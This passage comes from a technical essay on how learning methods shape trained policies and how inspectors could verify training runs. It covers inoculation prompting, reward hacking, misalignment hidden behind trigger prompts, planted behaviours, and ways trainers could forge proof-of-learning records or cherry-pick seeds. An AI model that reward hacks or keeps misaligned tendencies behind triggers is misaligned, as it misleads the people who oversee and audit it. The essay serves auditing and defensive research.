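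Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. In support of this, a similar instruction that didn't mention the behavior had no effect. In another test, they taught a model that someone named Alice writes in capitals and someone named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it. The same words in the training data can therefore affect models differently depending on what they already know.

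Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) independently developed the same technique and tested it in four settings, with at least five training runs in most cases. In one setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere always had high ratings in the training data and low ratings in the test data. A model told during training to rate such reviews higher was much less likely to rely on this pattern afterwards.

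For a model that tended to agree with users, training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the model had never learned to follow instructions, and none of the candidate instructions drew out the behavior, so the researchers could not use this test to choose between them.

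These two papers study imitation of given answers. In reinforcement learning too, when a model learns to reward hack, telling it that hacking is acceptable can stop the hacking from leading to wider misbehavior.

Whether this keeps the environment fixed depends on who writes the instruction. Under the definition used here, a prompt is an observation, so changing it changes the environment. But if the designer sells tasks with a grader and the buyer adds an instruction before training, the instruction is part of the buyer's method. The designer would then have to forbid added instructions or include every possible instruction in C.

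The models may also differ less than they appear to. Tan and colleagues found that certain prompts, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the wider misbehavior in the model they had protected. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Two policies that differ on ordinary questions may therefore share a tendency that appears in each under different conditions. For a designer, this is no more reassuring than a disagreement, because a test without the right prompt would miss the tendency.

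### Conventions that only one partner understands

Policies can also differ because of the random seed alone, even when every run succeeds. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Researchers often train Hanabi agents by *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning, so the copies develop conventions about what hints mean.

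Suppose a player has to decide whether to play or keep a hidden card, and a partner who knows the right choice can say only "red" or "blue". One training run might settle on "red" for play and "blue" for keep, and another on the reverse. Players trained together always choose correctly, but a player from one run paired with a partner from the other always chooses wrongly. The environment rewards both conventions equally, so a perfect score doesn't show which one an agent has learned.

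This happens in the full game. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) discusses a self-play method whose agents scored about 24 out of 25 when paired with their own copies, but under 3 when paired with agents from other runs. The runs used the same game, network design and algorithm. They also shared the same environment, if we treat a pair of copies as a single learner playing both hands. But from one player's point of view, the partner is part of the environment, so each run gradually created a different environment.

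In off-belief learning, an agent interprets earlier moves as if a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, had made them, and assumes that sensible play begins now. If someone chose the hint "red" at random, the agent can't take it as a signal about whether to play the card, so no private code can develop. The agent can still use the hint's literal content. Repeating the procedure, each time assuming that the policy just learned made the earlier moves, lets agents add conventions step by step from a common starting point.

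Hu and colleagues prove that the basic procedure has only one solution for each assumed past policy if the agent keeps a little randomness in its choices. After several repetitions of the procedure, their agents scored about 24 both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs. Because the game had not changed, this agreement came from the algorithm.

Of the experiments here, this one most clearly separates the learner's influence from the environment's. But it covers only one type of problem, in which success depends on matching a partner's arbitrary choice. An agent working alone has less need of conventions, though it may still have many equally rewarded ways to do a task.

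### Which training carries over

Some training affects behavior far outside the situations it used. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

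This supports part of Betker's view, since changing the model's training data changed its behavior in situations that looked quite different from that data. But the researchers changed the data for only one family of models, so the result can't show whether another company's model would respond the same way.

Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior. A designer who tested the model only in situations like its training environment would have missed the difference between these kinds of training.

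## What follows when the trainer chooses the learning method

Researchers picked the training methods compared so far for ordinary reasons, but a buyer who wants a particular policy can choose the algorithm, the starting weights, the order of the data and when to stop with that policy in mind. The constant learner is then no longer a contrived example, because the buyer can prepare a policy elsewhere, use it as the starting weights, run a few updates in the designer's environment and present the result as a product of that environment. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that holds training data, gives the example of a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and only then on the trust's data.

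A trainer can also exploit chance. Suppose a guarantee holds in 99% of training runs. A trainer who repeats the training 300 times with different random seeds has a 95% chance of getting at least one run that violates it, and can release the policy from that run.

### How much the starting weights can matter

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested how far starting weights alone can change the result of a standard algorithm. They trained image classifiers on randomly labeled pictures until the networks had memorized the labels. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In most cases the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, as did networks with ordinary random starting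 weights, but they were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those networks on new pictures.

The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, on new pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies, the penalty discourages large weights, and momentum carries part of each update into the next.

| Training on the correct labels | From random weights | From weights that had memorized random labels |
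|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With plain SGD, the weights moved only about a fifth as far from the memorizing start as from a random one, apparently just far enough to fit the correct labels. Two additions that most engineers already use nearly erased the effect of the memorizing start. When Liu and colleagues made the networks memorize more altered copies of each picture, plain SGD did even worse, but training with the additions was unaffected. This is encouraging for a designer who can insist on those additions, but it covers only one way of producing bad starting weights, and the researchers did not design those weights to survive training with the additions.

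Later work has found that the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affects what a network learns. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that SGD and a variant of L-BFGS, another standard optimizer, ended in separate regions of the space of possible weights, and that SGD's solutions generalized better. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, different optimizers produced different functions even when their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing optimizers deliberately to give models desired properties. A trainer with worse intentions could also choose an optimizer for harmful ends.

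Starting weights may also matter in reinforcement learning. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), small language models had to find a minimal set of features using a limited number of queries. Two independently trained copies of one model went through reinforcement learning with the same reward and settings. The first found an exactly minimal set in 56% of new cases, about the same as before, although it had stopped exploring and used all its queries for checking. The second fell to 6%. Its reward also fell, so it was not exploiting a flaw in the grader. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens.

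### Which restrictions an outsider can check

A designer who distrusts the trainer needs a restriction on learners that an outside inspector could check.

Bayesian updating fails this test if the inspector sees only behavior. For any finite sequence of actions, some prior makes those actions optimal, so a trainer can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still get the policy they want. The inspector would need the prior in writing before training began.

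*Asymptotic optimality* is even harder to check, because no finite record of behavior can refute or confirm it. Suppose a learner has pulled the safe arm a million times and never tried the other one. The trainer can still claim that it will start exploring at step 1,000,001. A learner can follow any policy for any finite number of steps and still be asymptotically optimal, so even a longer record couldn't rule out later exploration. Equally, a learner that has explored perfectly so far may pull the safe arm forever afterwards, even if the other arm is better.

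An inspector can observe a learner breaking a *regret bound*. If R(T) = √T, a learner in the two-armed example can lose at most 100 in its first 10,000 steps. If it has pulled the safe arm 300 times, it has lost 150 and broken the bound. The inspector needs to know what reward the better arm would have given, which the designer can supply. If the bound covers only expected regret, the inspector needs repeated runs, because an expected regret of 100 is compatible with a regret of 1,000 in one run out of ten.

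These tests cover only the environments the inspector runs. A program can respond differently to different histories, so a learner may meet the bound in 50 environments and break it in the next. To cover the whole class of environments, the inspector needs the learner's code and a proof that the bound holds in all of them.

An inspector who examines only the finished policy, for instance by measuring its failure rate on a sample of goals, can miss behavior that the trainer planted on purpose. This is one reason to check the training process too.

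### Recording a training run

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for trainers to prove that they had done the work of training a model, mainly to settle ownership disputes.

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. The trainer also records which examples each step used, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the size of the updates.
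2. The trainer encrypts this record so that only the inspector can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The inspector checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start.
4. The inspector finds the largest changes between successive saved weights, reruns those stretches of training and checks that the results roughly match.

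Without step 3, someone could take a finished model prepared elsewhere, train it for a few more steps, and claim to have started from lucky random weights.

Jia and colleagues also require the training algorithm to come from an accepted list or to have its own proof. Replay can establish that the declared method produced the policy, but a constant learner's training run would also replay perfectly. The designer therefore needs such a list, and someone has to decide which methods belong on it.

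The main burden for the trainer is storage. A model with a billion weights takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so saving it every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps takes 400 gigabytes.

The comparison in step 4 has to allow small differences, because different hardware gives slightly different results. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forged records could pass with a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. They say this is partly because nobody has described precisely how hardware noise affects training, so the inspector can't be sure how much difference to allow. They conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme robust without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists robustness and scaling to large models as unsolved.

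Proof-of-learning is meant to stop forgers who use less computing power than honest training would take. A trainer with something to hide may be willing to use more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore try to make it infeasible to find a second, false training history that leads to the same weights.

A training protocol can limit the trainer's control over the starting weights by deriving the random seed from the data. The trainer computes a *hash* of every example, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the example changes at all, and combines the hashes into a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one example in the declared dataset changes both, so the trainer can't simply declare the final weights to be the starting ones. The seed also includes a 32-bit number that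 the trainer chooses, to allow repeated experiments. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds for a given dataset, so the trainer can still try many runs and keep the one they prefer.

The inspector also checks for a temporary effect of training, in which a model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. If the saved weights show no such effect for the declared data, the trainer probably did not use that data at that point. Checking 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, these methods exposed records that joined two different runs, contained made-up intermediate weights or listed data the trainer had left out. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can miss small amounts of extra data, which may be enough to plant a behavior.

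### Making replay exact

An inspector who could reproduce training exactly would not have to allow any differences. Exact reproduction is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the resulting differences build up during training.

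In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got three types of graphics processor to produce identical weights for two fairly small networks. They trained at higher precision, rounded intermediate results and shared some of the rounding decisions with the inspector.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the arithmetic on all hardware. Two or more trainers do the same job and publish hashes of their saved weights. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first training step where the trainers disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. The fixed order slowed the training of a one-billion-weight model by about 60%, and the job must run at least twice. The buyer must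 also share the data with another party, which many buyers would refuse.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of arithmetic to an entire training run. The team published the model's data, code, a hash for each step and the weights at every hundredth step, so anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer. Training cost about five times as much as an optimized run, which limited the team to about a tenth of the data used for a comparable model that scores better. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they rely on many volunteers who each check some steps.

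In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the computation required by replaying only about 1% of updates, chosen at random. For every update, a program on the trainer's machine signs a record containing fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Each record depends on the previous one, so nobody can later replace a record undetected. For a model with two billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

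If the inspector replays 1% of updates, a trainer who makes 500 improper ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. The chance is 37% with 100 improper updates and 99% with one. The scheme therefore catches sustained cheating but usually misses a single altered update. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it almost always caught data changes as large as those earlier work had found effective for poisoning a model. However, their fast version assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate the signing program.

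### Proof without replay

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show others, without revealing the weights or data, that it carried out a stated computation. An inspector can check the proof within seconds without special hardware, but producing it is slow. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a thousand steps takes one to three days. Trusted hardware, which certifies what it has run, is much faster, but the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

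*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by proving the finished model's test score instead of each training step. The trainer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. An auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves what score the committed weights get. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on the length of training. The commitment prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test or substituting another model. But a policy prepared elsewhere can pass as easily as one trained in the designer's environment, because the auditor tests only the finished model.

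### When the learner gathers its own data

Most of these schemes were built for training on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the data don't exist until the learner acts, so the trainer can't derive a seed from them in advance. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply there. Laboratories also usually begin reinforcement learning with an already trained model. To rule out a policy prepared earlier, an inspector would need records of all that model's previous training.

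Replaying an update also checks only that the weights changed correctly, given the recorded attempts and rewards. The attempts could have come from a different environment, or a different grader could have scored them. The designer could supply some of the missing evidence by hosting the environment and signing every observation and reward it returns. The inspector would still have to check that the trainer used all the signed attempts, since training on only some of them can change what the model learns.
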